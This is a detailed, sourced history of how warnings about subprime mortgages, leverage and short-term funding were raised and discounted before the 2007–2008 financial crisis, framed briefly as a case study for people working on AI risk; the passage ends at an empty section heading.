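# Ignored Warnings in the Financial Crisis of 2006 to 2008, and What They Suggest for AI Developers

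## How mortgages, securities and short-term funding were connected

The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 began with losses on American home loans and ended with the failure or government rescue of several of the country's largest financial firms. *Origins of the Crisis*, a history by the FDIC, the federal agency that insures bank deposits, describes it as the most severe since the Great Depression. In 2009, Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Its *Conclusions*, published in January 2011, presented the majority view that the crisis had been avoidable and that the heads of financial firms and the officials who oversaw them had ignored warnings. Four commissioners dissented, in two separate statements. Evaluating these views requires some knowledge of how lenders funded home loans and who stood to lose when borrowers stopped paying.

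Most of the early losses came from subprime mortgages, which are home loans to borrowers with weak credit records, at higher interest rates than prime loans. The industry never agreed on an exact definition. As the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's staff noted in *The Mortgage Crisis* (2010), some counts classify loans by interest rate and others by lender, so figures for the size of the market differ somewhat.

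### The size of the market and the course of house prices

Lenders made $190 billion of subprime loans in 2001 and $600 billion in 2006, according to *Understanding the Securitization of Subprime Mortgage Credit*, a staff report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (Ashcraft and Schuermann, 2008). Subprime lending peaked in 2005, at $625 billion in one of the report's tables and $664 billion in another. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Graphics* put the 2006 total at 23.5 per cent of all mortgage lending that year, while the FDIC put it at 20 per cent. The New York report and the FDIC both relied on a trade publisher, Inside Mortgage Finance, but used editions three years apart, which may explain part of the gap. Lenders also made risky "Alt-A" loans to borrowers with better records but often without proof of income, and these grew from $60 billion to $400 billion between 2001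 and 2006.

The official house price series is the index in the Federal Housing Finance Agency's *Record Home Price Declines in Fourth Quarter; Isolated Pockets of Strength* (2009). The agency (FHFA) regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy and guarantee standard mortgages. The table shows the index figures alongside the lending figures from Ashcraft and Schuermann.

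| Year | Subprime loans made ($bn) | Subprime securities issued ($bn) | Securities as a share of loans | House prices, change over the year to the fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | – | – | – | +6.9% |
| 2001 | 190 | 87 | 46% | +6.8% |
| 2002 | 231 | 123 | 53% | +7.6% |
| 2003 | 335 | 195 | 58% | +7.6% |
| 2004 | 540 | 363 | 67% | +9.3% |
| 2005 | 625 | 465 | 74% | +9.4% |
| 2006 | 600 | 449 | 75% | +3.8% |
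| 2007 | – | – | – | −0.7% |
| 2008 | – | – | – | −8.2% |

These rates compound to a rise of about 64 per cent between the end of 1999 and the end of 2006. The FHFA's monthly index peaked in April 2007 and had fallen 10.9 per cent by December 2008. This index probably understates the swing in prices, because it covers only homes with loans that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac handled, and so misses most of the houses that subprime borrowers bought. The Case-Shiller index, a private series that the FDIC uses, rose 14.2 per cent in 2005 alone, peaked in July 2006 and eventually fell by more than 30 per cent. Some regions differed widely from the national averages. During 2008, prices fell by about a quarter in California, Florida and Nevada and rose slightly in Texas.

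### From the borrower to the investor

A borrower taking out a subprime loan of, say, $200,000 in 2006 often dealt with a mortgage broker, who earned a fee when the loan closed and usually had no further stake in it. The lender might be part of a banking group such as HSBC or a specialist company such as New Century Financial, which took no deposits. HSBC and New Century were the two largest subprime lenders that year, each lending a little over $50 billion.

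More than three quarters of the subprime loans made from 2003 to 2007 had a fixed rate for the first two or three years, then a variable and usually higher one. According to the FDIC, many borrowers qualified based only on their ability to make the low early payments. They could keep the house only if they refinanced before the rate changed, and a new lender would agree only while the house was gaining value. An end to rising prices was therefore enough to cause defaults, even without a recession or a fall in prices.

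The lender earned fees from the borrower and then a profit from selling the loan. In Ashcraft and Schuermann's example, loans with a face value of $100 million sell for $102 million because the buyer expects to collect interest for years. At that price, the $200,000 loan sells for $204,000, and the lender can lend the money again.

The buyer, known as the arranger, was often an investment bank, though some large lenders did the job themselves. The arranger gathered thousands of loans and sold investors the right to the payments, a process called securitization. Until the sale was ready, a bank could finance the loans with its own funds, but a specialist mortgage company had to borrow from a "warehouse" lender. That lender might advance $9 million against $10 million of mortgages and could ask for more collateral whenever it grew doubtful about the mortgages. Dozens of specialist mortgage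 companies failed in the first half of 2007, largely because they could not meet such demands.

The arranger then sold the pool to a trust, a legal entity that kept the loans out of reach of the arranger's and the lender's creditors. The trust issued securities in slices called tranches. Junior tranches took losses first and offered the highest return, while senior tranches took losses last. A rating agency judged how much protection each tranche needed to earn a given grade, up to AAA, the safest. The arranger paid the agency for this opinion and recovered its costs through fees and any premium investors paid above face value. A separate firm, the servicer, collected the monthly payments. As its fee, it took a fixed percentage of the outstanding balance before investors received anything.

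Pension funds and insurers wanted the senior tranches. The lower-rated ones were harder to sell, and many went into collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO pools other debts, often the junior tranches of many mortgage pools, and divides them into new tranches. The most senior of these often received an AAA rating too. The reasoning was that some of the underlying borrowers would always pay, and that the senior tranches had first claim on that money. The bank that assembled the CDO and the agency that rated it both earned more fees.

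Investors could buy protection on any of these securities through a credit default swap, a contract in which one party makes regular payments and the other covers the loss if a debt defaults. Neither party had to own the debt. Banks built "synthetic" CDOs out of swaps alone, so several sets of investors could lose money on the same mortgages.

Some of these securities ended up in vehicles that banks had set up as separate legal entities, whose assets stayed off the banks' balance sheets. These vehicles bought long-dated securities, including slices of mortgage pools and CDOs. They paid for them by issuing asset-backed commercial paper, very short-term debt secured on the vehicles' assets, which they had to renew every few days or weeks. Money market funds and other cautious investors bought the paper. The profit came from the difference between the interest on the securities and the lower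 interest on the paper. Structured investment vehicles, one well-known type, held $400 billion of assets by 2007, three times as much as in 2004.

### Who kept the risk

On paper, each sale moved the risk further from the original lender. The lender had to buy back a loan if it had misdescribed the borrower, but specialist lenders had little capital to do so. The FDIC's account stresses that participants largely passed the risk of the mortgage to the next participant in the chain.

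Banks kept a good deal of the risk that they appeared to have sold. *Securitization Without Risk Transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2012) examined conduits, which were bank-sponsored vehicles funded by commercial paper. It found that commercial banks had used conduits to securitize $1.3 trillion of assets while insuring them with explicit guarantees, so the banks had to pay if outside lenders stopped buying the paper. The study concluded that banks did this mainly to reduce their capital requirements, which were lower for assets in a conduit than for the same assets on a bank's books. Not all of the $1.3 trillion was mortgage debt, since conduits also financed other assets such as trade receivables.

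Banks also bought each other's products. The Commission traced one mortgage pool whose buyers included Fannie Mae, many international banks, structured investment vehicles and many CDOs. It concluded that securitization had concentrated risk, although officials thought it had spread the risk widely. Some of the firms best placed to know what was in the pools lost heavily on them, which makes it harder to argue that everyone knowingly sold bad loans to somebody else.

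### Why the chain was fragile

Financial firms buy most of their assets with borrowed money. Leverage, in its simplest form, is the ratio of a firm's assets to its capital, the funding that it does not owe to anyone and that absorbs losses first. A firm with $30 of assets for each dollar of capital owes the other $29. If the assets lose one thirtieth of their value, about 3.3 per cent, they are worth $29 and the capital is gone. More generally, a firm with leverage of *L* loses all its capital when its assets fall in value by 1/*L*.

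Even half that loss causes trouble. If the assets fall to $29.50, capital drops to 50 cents and leverage jumps from 30 to 59. To get back to 30 without raising new capital, the firm must sell $14.50 of assets, nearly half of what it owns, and use the proceeds to repay debt. If many firms hold the same securities and try this together, prices may fall again and force more sales. Whether such spirals did much of the damage is disputed. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, interviewed regulators and market participants for *Financial Crisis Highlights Need to Improve Oversight of Leverage at Financial Institutions* (2009). Some had seen such spirals and others had not. Prices may instead have been returning to sensible levels after years of overvaluation.

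The hypothetical 30 to 1 firm is close to the real cases. According to the GAO, Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley together had 22.5 dollars of assets per dollar of capital in 2002 and 30.5 in 2007. A 4.4 per cent fall in the value of their assets would have used up their combined capital in 2002, and a 3.3 per cent fall would have done so in 2007. However, the ratio was 28.6 in 1998, so the 2007 level was high but not entirely new.

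Commercial banks' leverage is harder to measure. The GAO's five large bank holding companies had a much lower ratio of 12.1 to 1 in 2006, but that ratio leaves out the off-balance-sheet vehicles and counts forms of capital that are weak at absorbing losses. Thomas Hoenig, who headed the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City during the crisis, testified to a House committee that the ten largest banking organizations had $34 of tangible assets for every dollar of tangible common equity, a stricter measure that excludes items such as goodwill and preferred shares.

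The other weakness was that short-term loans funded long-term securities. A vehicle that owns $10 billion of securities with ten years to run, and borrows the whole sum for thirty days at a time, has to find willing lenders about 120 times before the securities mature. If its commercial paper falls due evenly, it must repay or renew about $333 million every day. At a yield of 6 per cent, the securities bring in about $50 million a month. If lenders decline to renew, the first day's repayments exceed six months of income, and the vehicle fails unless it can sell securities quickly at a good price or its bank steps in. This can happen even if no homeowner has missed a payment. Doubts are enough to make lenders leave, because a thirty-day lender earns little by waiting to find out whether the doubts are justified, and those who leave first get all their money back. Lenders began to refuse in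 August 2007, and the amount of asset-backed commercial paper outstanding fell by nearly $400 billion before the end of the year.

Investment banks also depended on short-term borrowing, through repo, a loan, often overnight, in which the borrower hands over securities as collateral. The Commission found that some firms had to renew tens of billions of dollars of this borrowing every night, with subprime securities as the collateral. Ordinary banks also borrow for short periods and lend for long ones, but deposit insurance and emergency loans from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, protect them against runs. The "shadow banking system" of vehicles, repo and commercial paper served much the same function without those protections. Short-term funding and thin capital also made each other more dangerous, because a borrower has to sell assets when lenders refuse to renew its loans, and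 if it has little capital, a modest fall in prices can make it insolvent.

### Who supervised the chain

American supervision followed the legal form of each firm. The table gives the arrangement before the crisis, mostly as the GAO describes it.

| Type of firm | Supervisor | Main limit on borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| National banks | Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) | Minimum capital ratios |
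| State-chartered banks | Federal Reserve or FDIC, with a state regulator | Minimum capital ratios |
| Companies that own banks | Federal Reserve | Similar capital ratios |
| Thrifts (savings institutions) and their owners | Office of Thrift Supervision | Minimum ratios for the thrift; case by case for the owner |
| Investment banks | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Net capital rule for the trading firm; capital reports and a liquidity requirement for certain parent companies |
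| Non-bank mortgage lenders | Mainly state licensing authorities | No federal capital requirement |
| Off-balance-sheet vehicles | None | None |

Most of these rows could apply to the $200,000 loan. A state authority licensed the company that made it, the SEC oversaw the investment bank that packaged it, nobody supervised the vehicle that held part of it, and the OCC and the Federal Reserve supervised the bank that had guaranteed the vehicle. The GAO found that no agency had clear responsibility for the build-up of leverage across the system.

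The case is useful to people who study AI risk because the danger grew slowly, over months to a few years. Many people were in a position to see it, and some of them had the power to act. The Commission's prime example is the Federal Reserve, which alone had the authority to set prudent standards for mortgage lending and did not use it.

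## Warnings and answers from Jackson Hole in 2005 to the spring of 2007

Every August the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City invites central bankers and economists to a conference at Jackson Hole, Wyoming. The 2005 meeting honoured Alan Greenspan, who was about to retire after eighteen years as chairman of the Federal Reserve. Kahn (2005) summarized the proceedings for the bank in *The Greenspan Era* and described the praise for Greenspan's record as universal. House prices were then rising by more than 9 per cent a year, and subprime lending was at its peak.

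On the last day, 27 August 2005, Raghuram Rajan, the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, told the Jackson Hole audience that changes in finance might have raised the chance of a disaster (Rajan 2005, in *The Greenspan Era*). His speech later became the best-known early warning of the crisis and the replies became the best-known dismissal of one, though both were more qualified than their reputations suggest.

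### What Rajan predicted

In *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, the full paper behind the speech, Rajan judged that a greater ability to spread risk had, on net, made the world much better off. But he was concerned about what banks and fund managers were doing with that ability.

Banks could now package mortgages and sell them, but they typically had to keep the slice that took the first losses. They used the balance-sheet space that the sales freed for business that was harder to sell. His example was the back-up credit line, in which a bank promises to lend to a company if investors stop buying its commercial paper. The bank therefore has to lend when others won't. The guarantees that banks gave their own conduits worked in much the same way.

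Rajan worried that fund managers could take tail risks, meaning small chances of very large losses, without their investors noticing. A manager who sells guarantees against a borrower's default collects a premium in every year without a default. Suppose a guarantee covers $100 million, the premium is $2 million a year, and each year there is a 1 in 40 chance of losing the whole sum. The expected loss is $2.5 million a year, more than the premium, but the trade still has an 88 per cent chance of showing five years of steady profit. Managers also copied one another, since a manager who loses money along with all his rivals looks no worse than they do. Rajan traced both habits to how the industry paid and ranked its managers.

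His last concern, which he described as perhaps the most important, was that banks might be unable to supply liquidity in a new crisis, when everyone needed it. After Russia defaulted in 1998, investors fled commercial paper and put their money in banks, which lent it to companies that could no longer borrow elsewhere. This worked because the banks looked safe. By 2005 the banks depended more on liquid markets themselves, to hedge the complicated products they had created and the guarantees they had given, so in a new crisis investors might distrust them too.

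Rajan presented some data as evidence that banks had not become safer by selling risk. American banks' earnings had grown more volatile over twenty years. A standard measure of how far banks were from default had stayed flat or worsened in several industrial countries, and investors were paying less for a dollar of bank earnings relative to other companies' earnings. These figures are suggestive at most, because they measure ordinary fluctuations and his argument was about rare events.

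He concluded cautiously that the changes might have created a "greater (albeit still small) probability of a catastrophic meltdown", and that nobody would know whether the worry was serious until something tested the system. He gave no date or numerical estimate. Subprime lending was not his subject, and he mentioned mortgages only as an example of a risk that banks could sell. A reader who fully accepted his argument in August 2005 would have had reason to look harder at banks' guarantees and short-term funding, but would not have known which loans were bad or when to expect trouble.

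### Kohn's reply

Donald Kohn, a governor of the Federal Reserve, based his reply, *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (2005), on what he called the Greenspan doctrine. This doctrine holds that private firms, in protecting themselves, usually control risk better than government rules do. He granted that markets overshoot and that private firms do not always produce enough stability on their own.

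He first distinguished the amount of risk in the world from systemic risk, the danger that losses in finance will damage the whole economy. He argued that new instruments let investors choose how much risk to hold, so risk had moved toward those most willing to bear it. Investors might take larger losses as a result, but a wider spread of losses and more sources of credit would make lending less likely to stop.

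Kohn's argument is sound if the risk went to investors who could absorb it, but he did not examine where it had gone. A pension fund with no debt can withstand a loss on a mortgage security, whereas the same loss would force a conduit that had funded the security with thirty-day debt to sell it or draw on its bank. Banks had guaranteed so many conduits, and bought so many of each other's products, that much of the risk had gone to holders who could not absorb it.

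He then pointed out that output and inflation in industrial countries had varied much less over the previous twenty years, and that the volatility of financial asset prices had shown no clear upward trend. Options prices implied that traders expected this calm to last. Rajan had already said in his speech that we can learn little about tail risk from a long quiet period. A simple calculation supports him. If a catastrophe has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, the chance of twenty years without one is about 67 per cent. If the annual chance is 4 per cent, it is about 44 per cent. Twenty quiet years are therefore only about one and a half times as likely at the lower risk, so they are weak evidence that the risk has not doubled. Options prices add little evidence, since the traders had lived through the same twenty years.

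Kohn's best evidence was the experience of 2001 to 2003. Share prices had fallen unusually far and corporate defaults had risen, which he called tail events by most definitions. Even so, financial firms kept lending, and borrowers who lost one source of credit often had another. This was a real test, and the system passed. But Rajan questioned whether it had tested the right part of the system, because a large fall in share prices might do less harm than a shock to credit markets. This proved to be one of the most useful remarks of the day, because most people who own shares have not borrowed overnight to buy them, whereas the holders of mortgage securities often had.

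Kohn also questioned the alternative, the older, bank-based system that he thought Rajan was nostalgic for. Japan had kept that system and had suffered the worst financial strains of any industrial country in the previous fifteen years. Kohn argued that bank failures are slow to repair and that rescues encourage recklessness, whereas central banks could more readily cushion a crisis of market liquidity, as in 1998, by supplying money and lowering interest rates. Later events weakened this argument. The Federal Reserve took both steps from 2007 onward and may well have prevented something worse, but it did not prevent a deep recession. The distinction between the two kinds of crisis also broke down, because a run on market funding became a crisis at the banks that backed that funding.

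Finally, Kohn doubted that fund managers would hide risks for short-term gain. Most worked for large institutions that wanted to stay in business and protect their reputations, and he expected those employers to design pay accordingly. He thought government rules on pay would be easy to evade. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, both old firms with much to lose, took fatal risks anyway. Their failures show that concern for reputation was not enough to prevent such risks, but they don't explain why.

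Kohn conceded at the end that people might think the economy more stable than it was, or credit central banks with more power than they had. He favoured reminding the public of this uncertainty, but opposed changing policy to make investors more nervous.

### Summers, Shin and the mood of the room

Lawrence Summers, then president of Harvard and a former Treasury secretary, said from the floor that the basic premise of Rajan's paper was "slightly Luddite" and "largely misguided" (Kansas City Fed, 2005). He compared finance with transport. People once moved under their own power, then used tools they owned, and then came to rely on vehicles that belonged to others. Traffic grew enormously, and economies came to depend on it. The worst accidents became larger, but hardly anyone would want to go back.

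Rajan and Summers agreed that the changes in finance were beneficial on balance and that rare accidents might be larger. They disagreed mainly about whether the accidents deserved new rules. The history of transport does not obviously favour Summers on that point, since governments license pilots and investigate crashes. A deeper problem with the comparison with transport is that a bank that sells securities in a hurry lowers the price of what other banks own, whereas one aeroplane crash does not usually bring down other aeroplanes.

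Hyun Song Shin (2005), an economist at the London School of Economics, focused on this kind of feedback in the other formal comment, *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* He said that he had more sympathy with Rajan's diagnosis than Kohn did, and explained why with the story of the Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames that shook so violently when it opened in June 2000 that it was closed for more than eighteen months.

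People sway slightly from side to side as they walk, about once a second. On a crowded bridge, these movements would mostly cancel out if people swayed independently. With a thousand people, the chance that all of them would sway the same way at a given moment is 2 × (1/2)^1000, which is effectively zero. But everyone feels the bridge move, so they all adjust their balance at the same time. That pushes the bridge further, and everyone adjusts again, so the wobble keeps growing after the gust of wind that started it has passed.

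In Shin's comparison, the pedestrians are banks and the movement of the bridge is a change in prices. When prices fall, banks sell, which lowers prices further. He cited the stock market crash of 1987, when many investors followed strategies that required them to sell more as prices fell. He thought the danger had spread since then because more banks valued their assets at current market prices and so reacted together.

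The comparison also explained why nobody could see the danger in advance. The engineers found that the bridge began to wobble when about 160 people were on it and showed no outward sign of trouble with fewer. Markets might likewise absorb shocks well up to some threshold and amplify them beyond it, so good performance did not show how close the threshold was. Shin did not claim to know. He allowed that it might be too far away to worry about, but thought it safe to assume that recent changes had brought it a little closer.

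He also said that Rajan's proposal to regulate pay had no political chance at the time, and that a country adopting it alone would only weaken its own financial industry. He thought support for reform would depend on how severe the next crisis was.

Participants at Jackson Hole in 2005 disagreed about whether markets had become riskier and whether new regulation was desirable, according to Kahn's summary from that year. Shin largely agreed with Rajan's diagnosis. Erkki Liikanen, governor of the Bank of Finland, therefore oversimplified when he told the same conference three years later that Rajan had answered "yes" to his own question and all the critics had said "no" (Kansas City Fed 2008). Greenspan himself warned the 2005 meeting that long periods in which investors ask little extra return for taking risks have tended to end badly, and he predicted that the housing boom would simmer down.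 So it was acceptable to express general unease at Jackson Hole, and the resistance was to the idea that officials should act on it.

Much of what Rajan said about hidden tail risks, herding and, above all, liquidity proved correct. He was less accurate about where the losses would fall. He expected banks to lose money on the riskiest tranches, but many of their largest losses came from senior CDO tranches that they had considered nearly riskless. He also wanted supervisors to look beyond banks to hedge funds, which were not at the centre of the collapse.

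### Other warnings, 2002 to 2006

Robert Shiller of Yale is the economist most closely associated with warnings about the housing bubble. The second edition of his book *Irrational Exuberance*, published in 2005, added a chapter on housing and a series of American house prices from 1890 onward. Adjusted for inflation, prices had risen by about half since 1997, and he could not explain the rise with changes in building costs, population or interest rates. He warned that further increases could lead to larger falls, followed by personal bankruptcies, failures of financial institutions and possibly a worldwide recession.

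This is close to what happened, and Shiller identified the market where the trouble began. But he gave no date and said only that this could happen. He had also become much more worried between 2003 and 2005. In *Is There a Bubble in the Housing Market?* (2003), he and Karl Case found signs of a bubble in some cities but thought a nationwide fall in real prices unlikely, because prices in different cities would probably fall at different times. An official who consulted the leading expert on housing bubbles that year would have concluded that the damage would probably be local.

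The warnings from the Bank for International Settlements, a bank in Basel that serves central banks, concerned credit in general. In *Asset Prices, Financial and Monetary Stability* (2002), Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe studied past banking crises in many countries. They found that unusually fast credit growth together with unusually high asset prices had often preceded a crisis, and that the combination was a better warning sign than either alone. Borio and William White, the bank's chief economist, presented this work at Jackson Hole in August 2003, two years before Rajan spoke there. Their paper, *Whither Monetary and Financial Stability?*, argued that low inflation could hide a dangerous build-up of debt, because central banks watching only consumer prices would see no reason to raise interest rates. White repeated the argument in *Is Price Stability Enough?* (2006), citing the United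 States in the 1920s and Japan in the 1980s as examples of low inflation before a severe slump.

They advised central banks to sometimes raise rates in a credit boom even when inflation was low, and supervisors to make banks build up capital in good years. This advice was specific enough to follow, but they did not forecast which country would have a crisis, in which year, or through which kind of loan. Central bankers could reasonably reply that higher interest rates would put people out of work immediately to prevent a crisis that might be many years away. This objection is weaker against the proposal on bank capital, which would have done less harm and would have helped whatever the source of the losses.

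Nouriel Roubini of New York University came closest to giving a date. In the summer of 2006 he put the chance of an American recession in 2007 at 70 per cent, and on 7 September he presented his case to economists at the IMF. He expected a housing slump, expensive oil and the delayed effects of higher interest rates to cause the recession. The official committee that dates American recessions later put the start in December 2007, so he was early by most of a year.

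According to Stephen Mihm's August 2008 profile of him in the *New York Times Magazine*, Roubini also told the IMF audience that mortgage securities would unravel worldwide and could bring down investment banks, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. That would make his forecast the most complete of these, although Mihm was writing after much of it had begun to come true. Mihm reports that another economist at the event, Anirvan Banerji, treated Roubini as a habitual pessimist and objected that he had not used a mathematical model. The complaint about pessimism had some merit, because someone who often predicts recessions will sometimes be right, and listeners in 2006 needed a way to tell whether this was one of those times. Checking the mechanism he described, by asking who held the mortgage securities and how they had paid for them, would have been a better test than his record.

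### The first losses and the "contained" judgement

Evidence from actual loans began to arrive a few months later. On 7 February 2007, before house prices had fallen much nationally, America's two largest subprime lenders of 2006 both reported serious trouble. HSBC told investors it would set aside about $10.6 billion for bad debts from the previous year, about 20 per cent more than analysts expected, largely because of American mortgages. New Century said it would have to correct its reported results for most of 2006. Its warehouse lenders cut off funding in March, and it filed for bankruptcy on 2 April.

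On 28 March, between New Century's loss of funding and its bankruptcy, Ben Bernanke, Greenspan's successor as chairman of the Federal Reserve, testified to Congress's Joint Economic Committee. In *The economic outlook* (Bernanke, 2007), he said that the effect of subprime problems on the broader economy and financial markets "seems likely to be contained".

Bernanke argued that the loans in serious trouble were subprime loans with variable rates, which made up slightly less than 10 per cent of outstanding mortgages. Prime borrowers were still paying, as were fixed-rate borrowers of all kinds. He added that weakness in housing and some parts of manufacturing had not yet spread far. Employment was growing, consumers were spending, and exports had risen by about 9 per cent in 2006. He expected the economy to keep growing at a moderate pace.

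He acknowledged that delinquencies on the loans had climbed sharply and that flat house prices were making it harder for people to refinance. So many recent borrowers had defaulted early that he saw "serious doubt" about the standards lenders had applied. He called the near-term prospects for housing uncertain and said that the correction could be more severe than expected, that subprime problems might make it worse, and that it might also do more damage to employment and consumer spending. He said the Federal Reserve would watch the situation closely.

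These hedges all concerned the risk that trouble would spread from housing to builders, workers and shoppers. Bernanke noted that investors were examining mortgage securities more carefully, but he treated this as a reason for lenders to tighten their terms. He did not list the risk that banks or their vehicles might lose their funding. The Federal Reserve was still mainly concerned about inflation, and it had kept its interest rate at 5.25 per cent since the previous June.

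In April the Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, also described the trouble as largely contained. On 17 May, Bernanke said in a speech in Chicago that about 11 per cent of variable-rate subprime loans were in serious delinquency, roughly double the low point in 2005. He nevertheless expected no significant spillovers to the rest of the economy or to the financial system, because most homeowners had a cushion from past price rises and most of the lenders in trouble were not banks with insured deposits. The second reason was true of companies like New Century, but it left out the banks that had bought, financed or guaranteed the loans after such companies sold them.

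### Which premise failed

The "contained" judgement rested on the beliefs that subprime losses would be small relative to the economy and that they would stay with the people who had made or bought the loans. The first belief was too optimistic, but it would not have been disastrous by itself.

Lenders made about $1.8 trillion of subprime loans from 2004 to 2006. If nobody had refinanced or repaid early, three in ten borrowers had defaulted, and investors had recovered half of what those borrowers owed, the loss would have been about $265 billion. American shares had lost several trillion dollars between 2000 and 2002, and only a mild recession had followed. An economist comparing the two losses by size alone would have agreed with Bernanke.

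The comparison is misleading when borrowed money is involved, because a loss that looks small beside the whole economy can be enormous for the firms that hold it. If firms with 30 dollars of assets for each dollar of capital take $100 billion of the losses and raise no new capital, they have to sell about $2.9 trillion of assets to return to the same ratio. The actual adjustment didn't follow this arithmetic exactly, since firms could raise some capital or run with higher leverage for a time.

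Lenders also had reason to leave before the losses came, because in the summer of 2007 outsiders could not easily tell which conduits held bad mortgages. The belief that prime mortgages would hold up proved wrong too, but later, as house prices fell across much of the country and people lost their jobs. When lenders began to refuse asset-backed commercial paper in August 2007, the FHFA's national index of house prices was only four months past its peak.

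## From the funding freeze of August 2007 to the failure of Lehman

On 31 July 2007 two hedge funds that had invested in subprime mortgages, both run by the investment bank Bear Stearns, filed for bankruptcy. The lender American Home Mortgage filed on 6 August. It had borrowed through a commercial paper programme called Broadhollow, whose terms allowed it to repay late, and it now did so, paying interest well below the market rate. On 9 August the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three of its funds because it could no longer value their American subprime securities.

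These events were small, but money market funds, the main buyers of asset-backed commercial paper, had treated it as a substitute for cash. Broadhollow's lenders had to wait for their money, and BNP Paribas's investors could not withdraw theirs for the time being. Anyone with money in a similar vehicle had reason to check what it owned, but usually could not find out.

### How the run on commercial paper worked

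Asset-backed commercial paper outstanding fell by $190 billion in August 2007 and by another $160 billion before the end of the year, according to Covitz, Liang and Suarez (2009), in *The Evolution of a Financial Crisis*. Other counts put the total fall nearer $400 billion. Kacperczyk and Schnabl (2010), in *When Safe Proved Risky*, found a decline of 37 per cent, from $1.18 trillion in August 2007 to $745 billion in August 2008. The market shrank because lenders were withdrawing. If issuers had wanted to borrow less, the cost of borrowing should have fallen, but it rose from an average of 0.03 percentage points above the Federal Reserve's main interest rate in the year before the crisis to 0.46 points in the year after.

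Covitz and his co-authors had records of nearly 700,000 sales of paper by about 350 programmes. They counted a programme as suffering a run if, in any week, more than 10 per cent of its paper fell due and it sold no new paper. The run lasted until the programme sold paper again. Fewer than 5 per cent of programmes were suffering runs in a typical week before August. By the end of September more than 30 per cent were, and by the end of the year about 40 per cent. Earlier in 2007 programmes had often recovered from a run within weeks, but by December the chance of recovery in any given week was close to zero. The definition probably understates the trouble, because it leaves out programmes that sold a little paper at very high interest rates.

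Covitz and colleagues also tested whether investors were telling good programmes from bad. They estimated the probability of a run from each programme's type, sponsor, credit rating and right to repay late, and added a separate term for each week to capture any change in that probability that these characteristics did not explain. The weekly terms were large from the week of 9 August until the end of September and mostly faded afterwards. Covitz and colleagues concluded that the early runs were partly indiscriminate. This seems right, although some investors may have known things about individual programmes that the data did not contain.

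Investors paid attention to who would cover a loss. Structured investment vehicles and securities arbitrage programmes each held about a quarter of their assets in highly rated private mortgage securities, but banks typically promised to cover all of the arbitrage programmes' commercial paper and only part of the vehicles'. Investors largely stayed with the arbitrage programmes but pulled out of the vehicles, whose US commercial paper shrank from $84 billion in July 2007 to $15 billion in December.

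Those who stayed lent for shorter periods. Paper maturing in less than ten days made up 66 per cent of new sales in the first seven months of 2007 and 82 per cent in August and September. This was prudent for each lender but dangerous for the borrower, which had to renew its debt more often and could lose lenders at each renewal. If lenders to a vehicle that owes $10 billion shorten their loans from thirty days to five, it has to renew $2 billion a day instead of $333 million.

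Few of the lenders lost money. Kacperczyk and Schnabl report that borrowers repaid 97 per cent of the paper on time or soon afterwards, because the banks honoured their guarantees. The losses on the underlying securities therefore stayed with the banks. Citigroup alone sponsored 16 conduits with $92.6 billion of paper at the start of 2007. Banks that might have to find such sums at short notice began to hoard cash and became reluctant to lend to one another, so the run on these vehicles led to a shortage of money among the banks themselves.

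### What officials believed that week

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets American interest rates, met on 7 August, two days before BNP Paribas's announcement. It had good information about subprime mortgages. The Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee August 7, 2007 Presentation Materials* showed that borrowers whose mortgages backed the newest subprime securities were falling 60 days behind on payments sooner than earlier borrowers had.

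The committee left its rate at 5.25 per cent. The Federal Reserve's *FOMC statement* (2007) of that day mentioned volatile markets, tighter credit and a continuing correction in housing, but predicted moderate growth. According to the minutes, inflation was still the main concern. The committee publishes transcripts of its meetings after about five years. *Days Before Housing Bust, Fed Doubted Need to Act* (Appelbaum, 2013) quotes William Poole, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, betting that the upset in the markets would not fundamentally change the real economy. Bernanke wondered why about $100 billion of expected subprime losses had coincided with a fall of several trillion dollars in paper wealth. This was the right question, because a full answer would have led him to the banks' guarantees and short-term debts.

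Three days later the committee held an emergency telephone call. The European Central Bank had lent banks €94.8 billion on 9 August and another €61 billion on the morning of the call. The Federal Reserve also supplied $62 billion over the two days, by Kacperczyk and Schnabl's count. William Dudley, who managed the Federal Reserve's market operations, reported that American commercial paper was still trading, but that investors were lending for shorter periods and cutting off some borrowers.

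In the Federal Reserve's transcript *Conference Call of the Federal Open Market Committee on August 10, 2007*, Bernanke described the problem as one of information and trading. He said that subprime securities had stopped trading, that nobody knew what they were worth, and that more cash would help the market set prices again. He called it "a question of market functioning, not a question of bailing anybody out". Jeffrey Lacker of the Richmond Fed joked that markets were working fine and the quantities in some of them "just happen to be zero".

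Hoenig, the Kansas City president, asked whether banks were under pressure from credit lines. Timothy Geithner, president of the New York Fed, replied that the major diversified banks showed no sign of funding pressure and that some reported money flowing in, but that this could change quickly. Supervisors in Europe had reported no large bank in serious trouble, which Geithner cautioned "doesn't mean there isn't one". His answers were accurate, but they described the banks' funding only on that day. The guarantees would drain cash from the banks only as the conduits' paper fell due over the following weeks, so asking about the guarantees would have given earlier warning than asking about funding.

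Richard Fisher of the Dallas Fed asked what the central bank was getting in return for its help, given how recklessly creditors had behaved. Geithner answered that conditions would undermine a general promise of cash. His answer was reasonable for a loan lasting a weekend, but Fisher's question became harder to dismiss as the lending went on for months, because officials could have pressed the banks to build up capital while supporting them.

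Bernanke closed the call with a list of further steps: lending dollars to Europe through other central banks, cutting the discount rate (the rate at which banks borrow from the Federal Reserve), and cutting the main interest rate. The Federal Reserve took all of them within four months.

### Four months of larger loans

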